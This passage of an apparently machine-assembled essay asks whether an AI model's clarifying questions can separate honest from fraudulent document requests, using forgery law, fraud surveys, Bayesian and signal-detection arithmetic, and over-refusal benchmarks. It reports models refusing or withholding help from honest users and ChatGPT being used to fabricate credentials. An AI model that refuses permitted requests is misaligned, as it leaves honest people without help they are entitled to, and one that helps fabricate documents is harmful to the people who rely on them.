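# Do clarifying questions separate honest from fraudulent requests for documents?

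## Why the same document request can be honest or fraudulent

AI chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT write and edit documents on request. Some of these documents, such as receipts, pay stubs, employment letters and dated records, will be treated as evidence by someone else. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for a receipt for a taxi ride last month. He may have paid the driver forty pounds and lost the receipt, or he may have made up the ride to claim forty pounds from his employer. He can type the same request in both cases, and the assistant may have no other information.

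An assistant unsure about a request for a taxi receipt can write it, refuse, or ask what the receipt is for, when the ride took place, and who will read it. A clarifying question is a screening question if the assistant uses the answer to decide whether to help, and not only how. People disagree about whether screening questions work. Optimists expect the answers to distinguish a man who lost his receipt from a man who never took a taxi. Sceptics expect the questions to teach the second man what to say. Both sides need some idea of what the questions should detect, which is not obvious, because a document can be false even when the person asking for it is honest.

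### What makes a document fabricated

A fabricated document misstates its own origin, author, date or contents to a relying party, meaning the lender, employer, insurer or court that will act on it. A document can be full of untrue statements without being fabricated in this sense, because the untruth has to be about the document itself.

English forgery law draws nearly the same line. Section 9 of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* lists eight ways in which an "instrument" can be false. An instrument is false if it names as its maker someone who did not make or authorise it, or who never existed. It is also false if it contains wording that its supposed maker never wrote or approved, attributes an alteration to someone who did not make it, or gives a false date, place or circumstances of making. Anyone who alters a genuine instrument so that it becomes false counts as having made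 a false one.

Ormerod and Laird (2021), in the textbook chapter *Forgery*, sum up the rule with an old lawyers' phrase, that a forged document must "tell a lie about itself". In their example, a job applicant who invents qualifications in his letter of application has lied, but the letter is still what it appears to be, a letter from him. If he writes a reference in his employer's name that mentions the same qualifications, he has forged it. They apply the same reasoning to an old case in which the secretary and treasurer of a football supporters' club entered wrong sums in the books. The accounts were inaccurate but were still those two men's accounts.

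An employee who claims expenses for a taxi ride he never took is lying in his own name. But if he asks someone else to make a receipt in the taxi firm's name, the receipt is false whether or not he took the ride, because the firm did not issue it. An employee who lost his receipt and one who never took a taxi are therefore asking for the same false document.

If English law distinguishes the two men, it does so by what each intends the document to bring about. Under section 1 of the Act, forgery requires an intention that somebody accept the false instrument as genuine and, for that reason, act to their own or another person's prejudice. The prosecution must prove both parts of that intention. Section 10 defines prejudice mainly as financial loss, or as accepting a false instrument in the course of a duty, but excludes any act the person already had an enforceable duty to do. An employer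 who owes the fare anyway arguably suffers no prejudice by paying it. But if the company's expenses policy promises payment only against a genuine receipt, there may be no duty to pay without one, and the argument fails. So the legal difference between the two men may depend on an expenses policy that the assistant has never seen.

The courts have also had trouble distinguishing lies about a document from lies in it. In *Donnelly*, a jeweller wrote a valuation of jewellery that did not exist, to help defraud insurers. The Court of Appeal held the certificate false because it claimed to follow an examination that never took place. Three years later, in *More*, the House of Lords insisted that the lie must concern the making of the instrument, and did not mention *Donnelly*. A later Court of Appeal still applied *Donnelly*, but only to documents that can properly be made only if certain circumstances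 already exist. Ormerod and Laird find this baffling. A man who writes that he holds a first-class degree also implies that certain examinations took place, and on that reasoning every written lie would be a forgery. The same dispute affects a real taxi driver who signs a receipt for a ride nobody took. It mostly doesn't affect the receipts people ask an assistant for, since the assistant is not the taxi firm.

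### Honest requests that look the same

The most familiar honest request is to replace a lost record. If a passenger loses a taxi receipt, the firm can issue a second copy, and someone at the firm who asks an assistant to lay one out is doing nothing wrong. The passenger cannot issue one himself, although he may not know that. Because the ride did take place, making a new receipt with the right date and fare can look to him like simply replacing the one he lost.

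The same request can be honest or fraudulent depending on whether the person has authority to change the document. For example, a payroll clerk might ask an assistant to correct a pay stub that shows 32 hours when the employee worked 37. The employer made the stub, and the maker of a document is usually free to alter it. If the employee makes the same correction on his own copy, the figure is accurate, but the stub now contains terms his employer never wrote. An assistant asked only to change 32 to 37 can't tell whether the person has the authority to make that change.

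People also often write up events after they happen. They type the minutes of a meeting three weeks late, record a fall on the stairs the following Monday, or confirm a telephone agreement in a letter. Amundsen Davis, an American law firm, tells clients with an undocumented event in a dispute that they may make notes to aid memory, so long as they don't present the notes as made at the time. An honest late note can look the same as one falsely presented as made at the time.

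Requests for training specimens and film props are odder, because the customer openly wants a false document. For example, an accounts department may need altered receipts to teach new staff to spot them. The Law Commission, whose report led to the 1981 Act, explained why such papers are harmless. As Ormerod and Laird quote it, a forged document usually carries one message about the document itself (this is a cheque) and another for somebody to act on (pay this sum). Nobody acts on the second message of a prop. Whoever receives the file could still send it to a finance department the next day, but the request was honest if nobody meant to do that.

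### When an earlier date tells the truth

In *Backdating*, an article in the American journal *Business Lawyer*, Kwall and Duhl (2008) argue that whether it is wrong to give a document a date earlier than the day it was written depends on the purpose and effect. They distinguish backdating that memorializes, where the document records something that did happen on the earlier date, from backdating that fabricates, where it did not happen then.

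The standard example is a promissory note. A lender hands over the money in March, the parties agree to put the loan in writing, and in April somebody drafts the note and dates it to the day of the loan. Fredrikson, another American law firm, lists this as legitimate. Its examples of fabrication include invoices backdated to move revenue into an earlier accounting period, and a deed backdated to keep land out of a creditor's reach. Both depend on readers believing the false date. If they knew the true one, the accounts would show less revenue for the period and the creditor could pursue the land.

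Kwall and Duhl say that the line between memorializing and fabricating is often unclear, and that even a clear line does not always separate legitimate backdating from improper backdating. In an example from the National Law Review, a legal news site, a complicated business deal closes a day late, and the parties leave the planned date on all the papers because changing a large stack of loan documents would take time and money. The date is strictly untrue, but according to the site the practice is widely accepted and entirely legitimate because both parties have agreed to the earlier date. Neither party is misled, but a tax office that read the papers later and needed the actual date might be.

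A document's readers therefore matter even when the issue seems to be its date. Kwall and Duhl devote part of their article to whether disclosing the backdating can cure it. Under English law, according to Ormerod and Laird, a will or deed dated the 1st is false if its maker signed it on the 10th, even if it is his own, but he is guilty only if he also had the necessary intention. They mention a man who altered the date on a settlement so that it would predate an Act of Parliament and escape a tax.

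The taxi receipt involves two dates, the day of the ride and the day someone wrote the receipt. Last month's date is correct only for the ride. A receipt that states when each happened doesn't mislead anyone.

### What the three questions are looking for

Asking what the document is for can rule out some harms. The purpose might be to recover a fare, support a loan application, fill a gap in a personal file, or appear in a film. But the question is a poor way to tell the two employees apart, because both want reimbursement and can truthfully say so.

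A question about timing can refer to the event or to the document. Whether and when the event happened affects whether the document's contents are true, while when the document was created affects whether it is genuine. People who ask "when was this?" rarely say which they mean, so an honest answer to one question is easily mistaken for an answer to the other. The employee who took the taxi can truthfully give the exact day and fare and still end up with a receipt that the taxi firm never issued.

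The question about audience covers who will rely on the document and, more importantly, whether they will know how it came about. "My employer" is an innocent answer unless the employer will think the taxi firm sent the document, which would make it a fabrication. Five versions of the taxi request show how such facts make it honest or fraudulent.

| The paper | Did the ride happen? | Will its readers know who made it, and when? | Fabricated? |
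|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt in the taxi firm's name, sent to the finance department | Yes | No | Yes |
| Receipt in the taxi firm's name, sent to the finance department | No | No | Yes |
| Employee's own note with today's date, sent to the finance department | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee's own note with today's date, sent to the finance department | No | Yes | No, but the claim is a lie |
| Receipt in the taxi firm's name, on a training slide marked as a specimen | No | Yes | No |

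The purpose is the same in the first four rows, and the column about the ride does not match the last column. The column about the readers matches it in every row, partly because the definition of a fabricated document already mentions a person who will rely on it. The definition has good reason to include that person, since forgery under section 1 requires somebody to accept the instrument as genuine. The parties to the late closing escape blame because they know the real date, and the specimen is harmless because the trainees know it is a specimen. In each case, the answer depends on what the reader knows about how the document was made. Of the three questions, only the one about the audience brings this out.

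In the fourth row, an employee can lie about a ride in a genuine note, and the audience question won't reveal the lie. Only the first half of the timing question bears on it. The audience question comes closest to identifying fabrication, which is only one kind of fraud. Asking for the right fact also doesn't make it harder for the requester to lie in reply.

### Three kinds of user

Honest users answer clarifying questions truthfully because they have nothing to hide, but they may still want a document they should not have, like the passenger who thinks of a new receipt as a repair.

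The unprepared fraudster is dishonest but asks for the document without first working out a cover story, a false but innocent-sounding reason for wanting it. He may not even think of what he is doing as fraud. Angel Zhong, a professor of finance at RMIT University in Melbourne, says in Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) that when the gap between income and the loan they need feels impossible, some people start to see an altered payslip as a shortcut. Some people take a similar view of insurance claims. In a survey of 1,004 Australian adults for FICO, a company that sells credit scores and fraud-detection software, 73% rejected adding false items to a claim, but 23% thought it acceptable in some circumstances, as did 44% of Gen Z. An opinion piece by Hughes (2026), *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, argues that the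 assistant itself leads honest people into fraud. If that happens, the same person may start a conversation as an honest requester and finish it as an unprepared fraudster.

A prepared fraudster knows which answers are accepted. He might belong to a criminal organisation or be the man with no taxi, making his second attempt.

### How often people make false documents with AI

The most quoted recent figure comes from Australia, where 18% of 1,018 respondents to the AI Mortgage Document Survey, published in October 2026, said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan. OurTop10, which Information Age describes as a research platform, commissioned the survey from the survey company PureProfile. Neither of the two news reports on the survey says how OurTop10 earns its money. *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents* (Martin, 2026) reports that 10%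 of respondents named bank statements, 9% employment documents, 6% payslips or other proof of income, and 3% a competing lender's rate offer. Respondents could choose several, so the figures overlap.

Information Age points out that the survey did not distinguish people who prepared truthful documents from people who falsified them, so its figure is not a fraud rate, despite what the headlines suggest. Someone who had an assistant tidy up an accurate employment letter seems to count, though an AI-made bank statement is harder to explain innocently. The two reports also disagree about who the respondents were. Martin describes a nationally representative sample, while Information Age describes 1,018 borrowers. The difference is large because many Australians have never applied for a home loan.

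The age figures raise further doubts about the survey. Both reports give 56% for Gen Z and 36% for Millennials. Suppose Gen Z made up a fifth of the sample and Millennials three tenths, roughly their shares of Australian adults. The total would then be about 22% (0.2 × 56 + 0.3 × 36), even if nobody older had used AI on a document. The reported total is 18%, so either the sample did not mirror the adult population or the age figures measure something else. The survey is decent evidence that the practice exists among ordinary borrowers, but it is a poor guide to how common it is.

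Equifax, a credit bureau that also sells identity and fraud checks, has firmer evidence because it counts fraud that lenders have flagged. The Adviser, a magazine for mortgage brokers, reports that Equifax's listings for false documents rose 14.3% in 2025, particularly for mortgages, personal loans and car loans, while listings for fraud through third parties fell 4.6%. More applicants seem to be committing the fraud themselves. Martin, in *AI-fuelled first‑party fraud surges as lenders fight $1.5bn battle*, attributes the shift to financial stress and easy-to-use AI tools. That may well be right, but the listings cover all false documents, not only those made with AI, and the count also depends on how well lenders notice forgeries.

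The largest sums in the Australian news are even weaker evidence about AI, because they measure the value of suspect loans, not how many of the documents behind them came from an assistant. Commonwealth Bank reported suspected mortgage fraud of around A$1 billion, and National Australia Bank found around A$150 million linked to a group known as the Penthouse Syndicate, according to Broker Daily's *Lenders stop $1.5bn in fraud as risks rise*.

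*Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026), an article in the trade publication *Accounting Today*, reports that AI has become the most common way to fake expense receipts, the kind of document in the taxi employee's case. People generally used specialised website templates before. The article's summary includes no figure or named survey to support this ranking, which matters because the companies that count fake receipts often sell the software that detects them. The ranking also doesn't show whether fraud has increased, since AI could overtake the templates while the number of fake receipts stayed the same.

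Before asking any questions, an assistant would want to know what share of all such requests are dishonest. None of these figures gives that base rate. The surveys count people and Equifax counts flagged applications, but neither counts the honest requests for receipts and letters that would make up the rest of the total.

There are case reports on organised groups but no data on rates. OpenAI publishes accounts of misuse that it has found and stopped. It is well placed to observe this misuse but has an interest in how it is portrayed. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes a scam called Operation False Witness. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* recounts that the scammers posed as law firms, impersonated US authorities, and used ChatGPT to write legal-style messages and fabricate credentials. Victims hoping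 to recover lost money paid fees in advance, including a 15% service fee. The victims were the relying parties here, and the credentials they relied on misstated who was behind them.

In July OpenAI described a network based in Cambodia that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that such groups rarely keep to one type of scam and "opportunistically employ whatever narratives" serve them. The network kept up false identities and charged people for fabricated fines, and its own messages suggest hundreds of targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams*. OpenAI could not verify the losses. People who routinely invent identities to deceive victims could presumably also give an assistant a false reason for requesting a document.

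They can also use other platforms or AI models. The February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a covert influence campaign, and who described wider operations that included forging documents. OpenAI's model refused at least once. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Intelligence Report Identifies New Tactics in AI-Enhanced Scams* says that the user and his associates used other platforms and AI models.

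## How to measure whether a question separates the two groups

There is no published base rate for receipt requests, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 requests for taxi receipts and 100 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 10%. Of the 100 fraudsters, 60 are unprepared and 40 are prepared.

The assistant asks one screening question and helps anyone who gives an acceptable answer. Suppose 95% of honest users answer acceptably, along with half of the unprepared fraudsters and all of the prepared ones. Then 855 honest users and 70 fraudsters pass, so 7.6% of the 925 people who pass are fraudulent. Of the 75 who fail, 30 (40%) are fraudulent.

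The question reduces the fraudulent share of the people the assistant helps only from 10% to 7.6%, because all the prepared fraudsters gave acceptable answers. An unacceptable answer is much stronger evidence, but most people who give one are still honest.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of fraud are the number of fraudulent requests divided by the number of honest ones, here 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of an answer is how much more often fraudsters give it than honest users do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes one multiplication:

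odds of fraud after the answer = odds of fraud before × likelihood ratio

In the example, 70% of fraudsters and 95% of honest users give an acceptable answer, so its likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Multiplying the odds of 1/9 by 0.74 gives about 0.082, the same 70 to 855 as before. 30% of fraudsters and 5% of honest users give an unacceptable answer, so its likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the odds to 6/9, or 2 to 3.

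As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. An innocent-sounding answer is therefore evidence of honesty only if honest people are more likely than fraudsters to give it.

The odds form also separates the base rate from the likelihood ratios, and people may disagree about either. Someone who thinks only 1% of receipt requests are fraudulent can accept the same likelihood ratios and reach quite different conclusions. At that base rate, the chance of fraud after an unacceptable answer is about 6%, so if an assistant refused everyone who gave one, about 94% of the people it refused would be honest.

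Asking more questions helps less than the first question's result would suggest. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter for doctors, warns that the results of successive tests combine simply only if the second test works equally well whatever the first one showed. Screening questions are unlikely to meet that condition, since a fraudster who has prepared one answer has probably prepared the others. Suppose the assistant asks the 925 people who passed a second question, and 95% of the honest users, half of the remaining unprepared fraudsters and all the prepared ones pass again. The fraudulent share falls to 6.3%, not the 5.7% that multiplying by 0.74 twice would give. After four questions in total, it is 5.6%. A fifth raises it slightly, because few unprepared fraudsters remain and each question still rejects 5% of the remaining honest users.

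### When fraudsters learn the answer

Now suppose that fraudsters have learned from the assistant's questions and refusals which answer it accepts, and 98 of the 100 pass. Honest users answer as before. Of the 953 people who pass, 10.3% are fraudulent, slightly more than the 10% before the question. The likelihood ratio of an acceptable answer is now 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, so an acceptable answer is now slight evidence of fraud.

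This happens because honest people sometimes answer clumsily. A man who lost his receipt has no reason to rehearse his answer, and he may have forgotten the date, misunderstood the question, or resented it and typed something curt. In the example, 5% of honest users fail for reasons like these, so once fewer than 5% of fraudsters fail, a failed answer becomes evidence that the user is honest.

The shift is much larger for the people who fail. Of the 47 who now fail, 45 are honest, so the chance of fraud after an unacceptable answer has dropped from 40% to about 4%. The assistant is now refusing a group with a larger share of honest people than the group it helps.

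### Separating better judgement from more refusals

An assistant could also stop more fraud by refusing more people, without getting any better at recognising fraud. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use, can distinguish better recognition from more frequent refusal. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection among the theory's applications.

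Treat an unacceptable answer as an alarm that makes the assistant refuse. The hit rate, H, is the share of fraudsters who set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of honest users who do, and each of those is a false refusal. Discriminability is then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, and smaller proportions have negative values.

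Before fraudsters learn the answer, H is 0.30 and FA is 0.05. Their z values are −0.52 and −1.64, so d′ is about 1.12. Afterwards, H falls to 0.02, with a z of −2.05, while FA stays the same, so d′ is about −0.41. A d′ of zero means that the alarm doesn't distinguish the groups, and a negative one means that honest users set it off more often than fraudsters do. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to people mixing up their responses, but this one is negative because the fraudsters have become better than honest users at giving the expected answer.

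In signal detection theory, each user produces some amount of suspicion. Fraudsters produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The amount of suspicion at which the assistant refuses is called the criterion. It is measured as c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], where H is the share of fraudsters refused and FA is the share of honest users refused, so a lower c means the assistant refuses more readily. Lowering the criterion stops more fraudsters but also refuses more honest users.

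The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example with two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces he has seen before and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2. The second person looks better at recognising old faces and worse overall only because he says yes more readily.

Suppose the assistant grades answers more strictly and now refuses 20% of honest users. With d′ still at 1.12, it would refuse about 61% of fraudsters. It would stop 61 frauds instead of 30, but false refusals would rise from 45 to 180, which is more than four extra false refusals for each extra fraud stopped. Counting only the frauds stopped would make this look like a great improvement. Even an assistant that refused a fifth of all requests at random, with a d′ of zero, would stop 20 frauds.

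Even the figure of 61 is optimistic. It assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in each group, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. That assumption is doubtful in this example because 40 of the fraudsters have prepared good answers. Stricter grading can catch at most the other 60, unless it is strict enough to refuse many honest people whose answers are just as good.

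Researchers have started to measure AI models this way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They find that a model's standing instructions mostly shift its threshold. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write text, hold back when they should not act. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32) while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model acted more readily but was about as good as the older one at distinguishing when to act from when not to. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a higher d′ than GPT-5.4 (1.78 against 1.37), so discriminability can improve from one model to the next.

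*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research requests, has a more extreme case. Some of the requests are benign and others are "dual-use", meaning that the answers could also serve a harmful purpose. The model Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of requests overall, but its refusal rates for dual-use and benign requests were only 3.8 percentage points apart. That gap somewhat understates how well the model separates the two groups, because the rates can't differ much when a model refuses nearly everything. Even so, a model with a d′ of 1.12 that refused 90% of benign requests would refuse about 99% of dual-use ones, a gap of nine points, which is still larger than Kimi's.

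All of these tests use requests that the researchers have already labelled. To test a screening question, someone would have to find out which users were honest, and the choice of whom to test could distort the result. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes the same problem in medicine, where early studies often compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers and so make a test look better than it is. It lists thirteen studies of one type of scan for the spread of lung cancer, in which the likelihood ratio of an abnormal result ranged from 0.5 to 37. A trial that compared cooperative volunteers with careless fraudsters would probably make a screening question look better than it is for the same reason.

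### When to help, and when to ask

Neither d′ nor the likelihood ratio settles whether to help, since that also depends on what is at stake. If p is the probability that a request is fraudulent, then helping brings an expected harm of p × (harm of helping a fraudster) and an expected benefit of (1 − p) × (benefit to an honest user). Helping is worthwhile when the benefit is larger. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

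help when p/(1 − p) < benefit to an honest user ÷ harm of helping a fraudulent one

The left side is the odds of fraud. If helping a fraudster does five times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, the assistant should help when the odds of fraud are below 1 to 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 17%.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version, in which benefit and harm are differences between treating and not treating. For an assistant, they are differences between helping and refusing. An honest passenger loses little by a refusal if he can easily get a duplicate from the taxi firm, and refusing a fraudster prevents little harm if he can get the same receipt from another tool in two minutes.

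The classic model also assumes that the stakes don't change with the probability. That may be wrong here, because prepared fraudsters are more likely to pass the question. All 40 of the prepared fraudsters in the original 100 are among the 70 who pass. If each does three times as much harm as an unprepared one, the question stops 30% of the fraudsters but only a sixth of the harm.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* also recommends testing only when the result could change what the doctor does. In its example, a patient whose chest pain is typical of heart disease has a 90% chance of having the disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would begin treatment even at 76%, so they have no reason to order the test.

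A screening question is worth asking only if some answer would change the decision. In the original example, the chance of fraud is 7.6% after an acceptable answer and 40% after an unacceptable one. With break-even at 17%, the assistant should help the first group and refuse the second, so the question is useful. If the harm were equal to the benefit, break-even would be 50% and the assistant should help everyone, whatever they answered. If the harm were twenty times the benefit, break-even would be about 5% and the assistant should refuse everyone, whatever they answered. This question is useful only if the harm is between about 1.5 and 12 times the benefit.

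The table compares the policies when the harm is five times the benefit. It gives the net result in units of the benefit to one honest user and ignores the trouble of answering.

| Policy | Honest users helped | Fraudsters helped | Fraudulent share of those helped | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone without asking | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 400 |
| Ask, before fraudsters learn the answer | 855 | 70 | 7.6% | 505 |
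| Ask, after fraudsters learn the answer | 855 | 98 | 10.3% | 365 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | None helped | 0 |

Asking is the best policy at first, but it becomes worse than not asking once fraudsters learn the answer. The chance of fraud is then below 17% after either answer, so the assistant should help whatever the user says. If it keeps refusing people who answer clumsily, it turns away 45 honest people to stop two fraudsters. If the harm of helping a fraudster were higher, between about 9 and 22 times the benefit of helping an honest person, it would even be better by this arithmetic to help people who answer badly and refuse those who answer well. That policy wouldn't work for long, since fraudsters could easily learn to answer badly.

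The base rate matters as much as the stakes. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows that a test is worth doing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, she should treat without testing. With harm at five times the benefit and the original mix of fraudsters, the receipt question is worth asking only when the base rate is between about 3% and 21%. Any drawback of asking, such as honest users giving up in annoyance, would narrow that range.

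These thresholds assume that every answer either passes or fails. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many medical tests give graded results and argues that treating them as pass or fail leads doctors to test too little. An assistant can also grade answers, and require stronger evidence before refusing when fraud is rare. A question that seems useless as a pass-or-fail test might then be worth asking, as long as honest and dishonest users answer it differently.

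## The case for asking before deciding

People who favour asking expect honest and dishonest users to answer differently, because they believe that honest users have useful facts to add and that at least some dishonest users balk at lying outright. They also argue that a user who gives a false answer takes on the blame for what follows, and that asking is part of taking reasonable care.

The question doesn't have to work well to be worth asking. In the example of 1,000 receipt requests, asking one question meant turning away 45 honest users. If helping a fraudster does five times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, stopping nine frauds makes up for that. Forty of the 100 fraudsters had prepared their answers, so asking is better than helping everyone if more than nine of the other 60, or 15%, fail the question.

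### What honest users leave out

People often leave out the fact that would clear them because they don't know anyone doubts them. A payroll clerk who asks an assistant to change 32 hours to 37 on a pay stub has no reason to add that she runs the payroll. A trainer who wants an altered receipt for a slide may not think to say that the slide will carry the word "specimen". If the assistant refuses either request, it makes a mistake that one question might have prevented.

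In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such missing facts matter. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. They simulated 5,970 conversations in which the user follows up on the model's first reply, and tested 14 models. For each request, they listed the harmless pieces of information the user needed, 18 on average, and counted how many the model supplied.

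| What the user said | Share of the checklist supplied, from the lowest model to the highest |
|---|---|
| The bare request, one message | 10.5–37.6% |
| The request with its purpose, one message | 25.1–72.1% |
| Several messages, none explaining the purpose | 15.3–49.6% |
| Several messages, at least one explaining the purpose | 37.0–75.2% |

The models evidently had the information but withheld it. The gain from the top row to the bottom row exaggerates the effect of explaining, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to cover items. A fairer comparison is between conversations of several messages with and without an explanation, where the explanation added 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share rose from 42.8% to 65.4%.

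The users in these conversations volunteered their explanations, so the benchmark shows that the missing facts are valuable but not that a question would bring them out. It probably would in many cases. A person who is refused may give up or argue, but when simulated users complained without adding anything new, the models supplied less than in their average reply.

Harmful replies also became more common over the course of conversations with an explanation. Zheng and colleagues had another AI model rate each reply for harmfulness, and counted the conversations in which at least one reply crossed a fixed threshold. Between the first reply and the end of these conversations, that share rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest increase, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest. Some of the rise is due to length, since each additional reply is another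 chance to cross the threshold. But harmfulness scores rose less in conversations of several messages without an explanation, so the explanations themselves seem to have made the models more willing to give harmful replies.

The decisive limit of CarryOnBench is that every simulated user is honest. The researchers took the users' innocent purposes from human-checked annotations so that no explanation would hide a bad motive. The benchmark can therefore show false refusals falling, but not how many more fraudsters would get help. A dishonest user who typed the same explanation would presumably get much the same reply. CarryOnBench is good evidence that honest users have something to add, but it doesn't test whether dishonest users can copy what they say.

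### Reluctance to lie outright

A man who never took a taxi can ask for a receipt without telling the assistant anything false, by leaving out that there was no ride. If the assistant asks when the ride took place, he has to make up an answer, admit there was no ride, or leave. Supporters of asking expect some people who were comfortable with the omission to stop rather than lie.

Most of the evidence that people dislike lying comes from a simple experiment. Someone rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives more money for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with what fair dice would give. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies that used this or a similar design, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries.

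Suppose the top payment is a dollar and honest reports would average 50 cents. According to Abeler and colleagues, participants in a typical experiment take home 62 cents, so they give up about three quarters of the extra 50 cents they could get by lying. Neither raising the stakes 500-fold nor repeating the task up to 50 times changed this much.

The three-quarters figure is a share of the money, not of the people, and the experiments usually can't show how many people lied. A bigger problem for screening questions is that the participants were ordinary people who happened to find themselves with a chance to cheat. Abeler and colleagues excluded studies in which people could choose to join after learning the rules. Someone who asks for a receipt for an imaginary ride has already decided to deceive his employer, so he is probably more willing to lie than the average participant, though there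 may still be people he won't lie to or things he won't lie about.

The same researchers ran new experiments to find out why people hold back, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the share of winning draws rose from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim aroused less suspicion when winning was common. Questions about receipts have the same problem, because the acceptable answer is also the usual one. If 90% of the people who ask for a receipt really took the taxi, a man who falsely says he did will arouse little suspicion.

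Participants also lied less when a computer recorded the true draw and the experimenters could look it up. An assistant has no record of taxi rides to check, so this effect helps only if the user believes the assistant has such a record.

#### What happens when somebody asks directly

Experiments on negotiation come closer to a screening question, because one person has something to hide and the other can ask about it. Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, ran one study with 80 people and another with 74 pairs. They found direct questions reduced deception, particularly lies of omission, where a person keeps quiet about something relevant. But the questions may also have increased lies of commission, where a person says something false. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, give the same account of the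 findings and describe the studies as scenarios in which people imagined being questioned.

Both effects matter to an assistant. When asked, some people who would have kept quiet tell the truth, so the question works, but others lie and get the document. People also have less reason to tell the truth to an assistant than in a negotiation. A seller who admits that the car has a fault can still sell it for less, whereas an employee who admits that there was no ride has nothing left to claim. The share who switch to lying could therefore be larger with an assistant than in a negotiation.

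#### Lying to a machine

People may also care less about how they appear to an assistant because it is a machine. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested this in two experiments with 848 people. Participants flipped a coin ten times at home and reported the results, earning two Swiss francs for each successful flip. Some reported to a person over Skype, by voice or in writing. Others filled in a web form or spoke to an automated system that used recordings of the experimenters' voices.

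People who called a person reported about 54% successes, and people who used the form reported about 62%. An honest group would average 50%. Cohn and colleagues estimate the cheating rate, meaning how often people reported a failed flip as a success, by dividing the excess over 50% by the 50% of flips that should have failed. The rate was 7.6% on the call and 23.4% on the form. People who wrote to a person reported 55.9% successes, close to the spoken call, and people who reported to the automated voice claimed 60.1%, close to the form. Cheating therefore seems to have depended on whether a person was there, rather than on typing or a human-sounding voice. A summary from the University of Michigan School of Information gives cheating rates of 9% for reports to a person and 22% for reports to a machine, apparently because it pools the spoken and written versions.

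In the second experiment, participants chose between the call and the form. They split almost evenly, but were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had claimed in an earlier round. If people choose AI assistants in the same way, the dishonest people who use them will be those who least mind lying to a machine. The effect may be smaller than in the experiment, because few people would ask a colleague to make a false receipt, so most dishonest users have no human to choose instead.

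The web form and the recorded voice were much simpler than a modern chatbot. The researchers collected the data for their first experiment in 2013 and 2014, and told participants that nobody would ask them follow-up questions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), reviewing later research, reports that people cheat less in front of a robot or digital avatar that shows awareness of the situation than when alone, even if it can't intervene. An assistant that remarks on what the user has just written might have some of that effect, but nobody seems to have tested this with requests for documents.

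#### Leaving the dishonest part unsaid

A second line of research studies people who have a machine cheat for them, which is closer to asking for a false receipt. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used the die-rolling task again. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls. Other participants told a machine how to report for them, and their honesty depended heavily on how they gave the instruction.

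When people had to specify which number the machine should report for each possible roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose among example datasets to train it, about half were. When they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability, since a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to say that the machine should lie.

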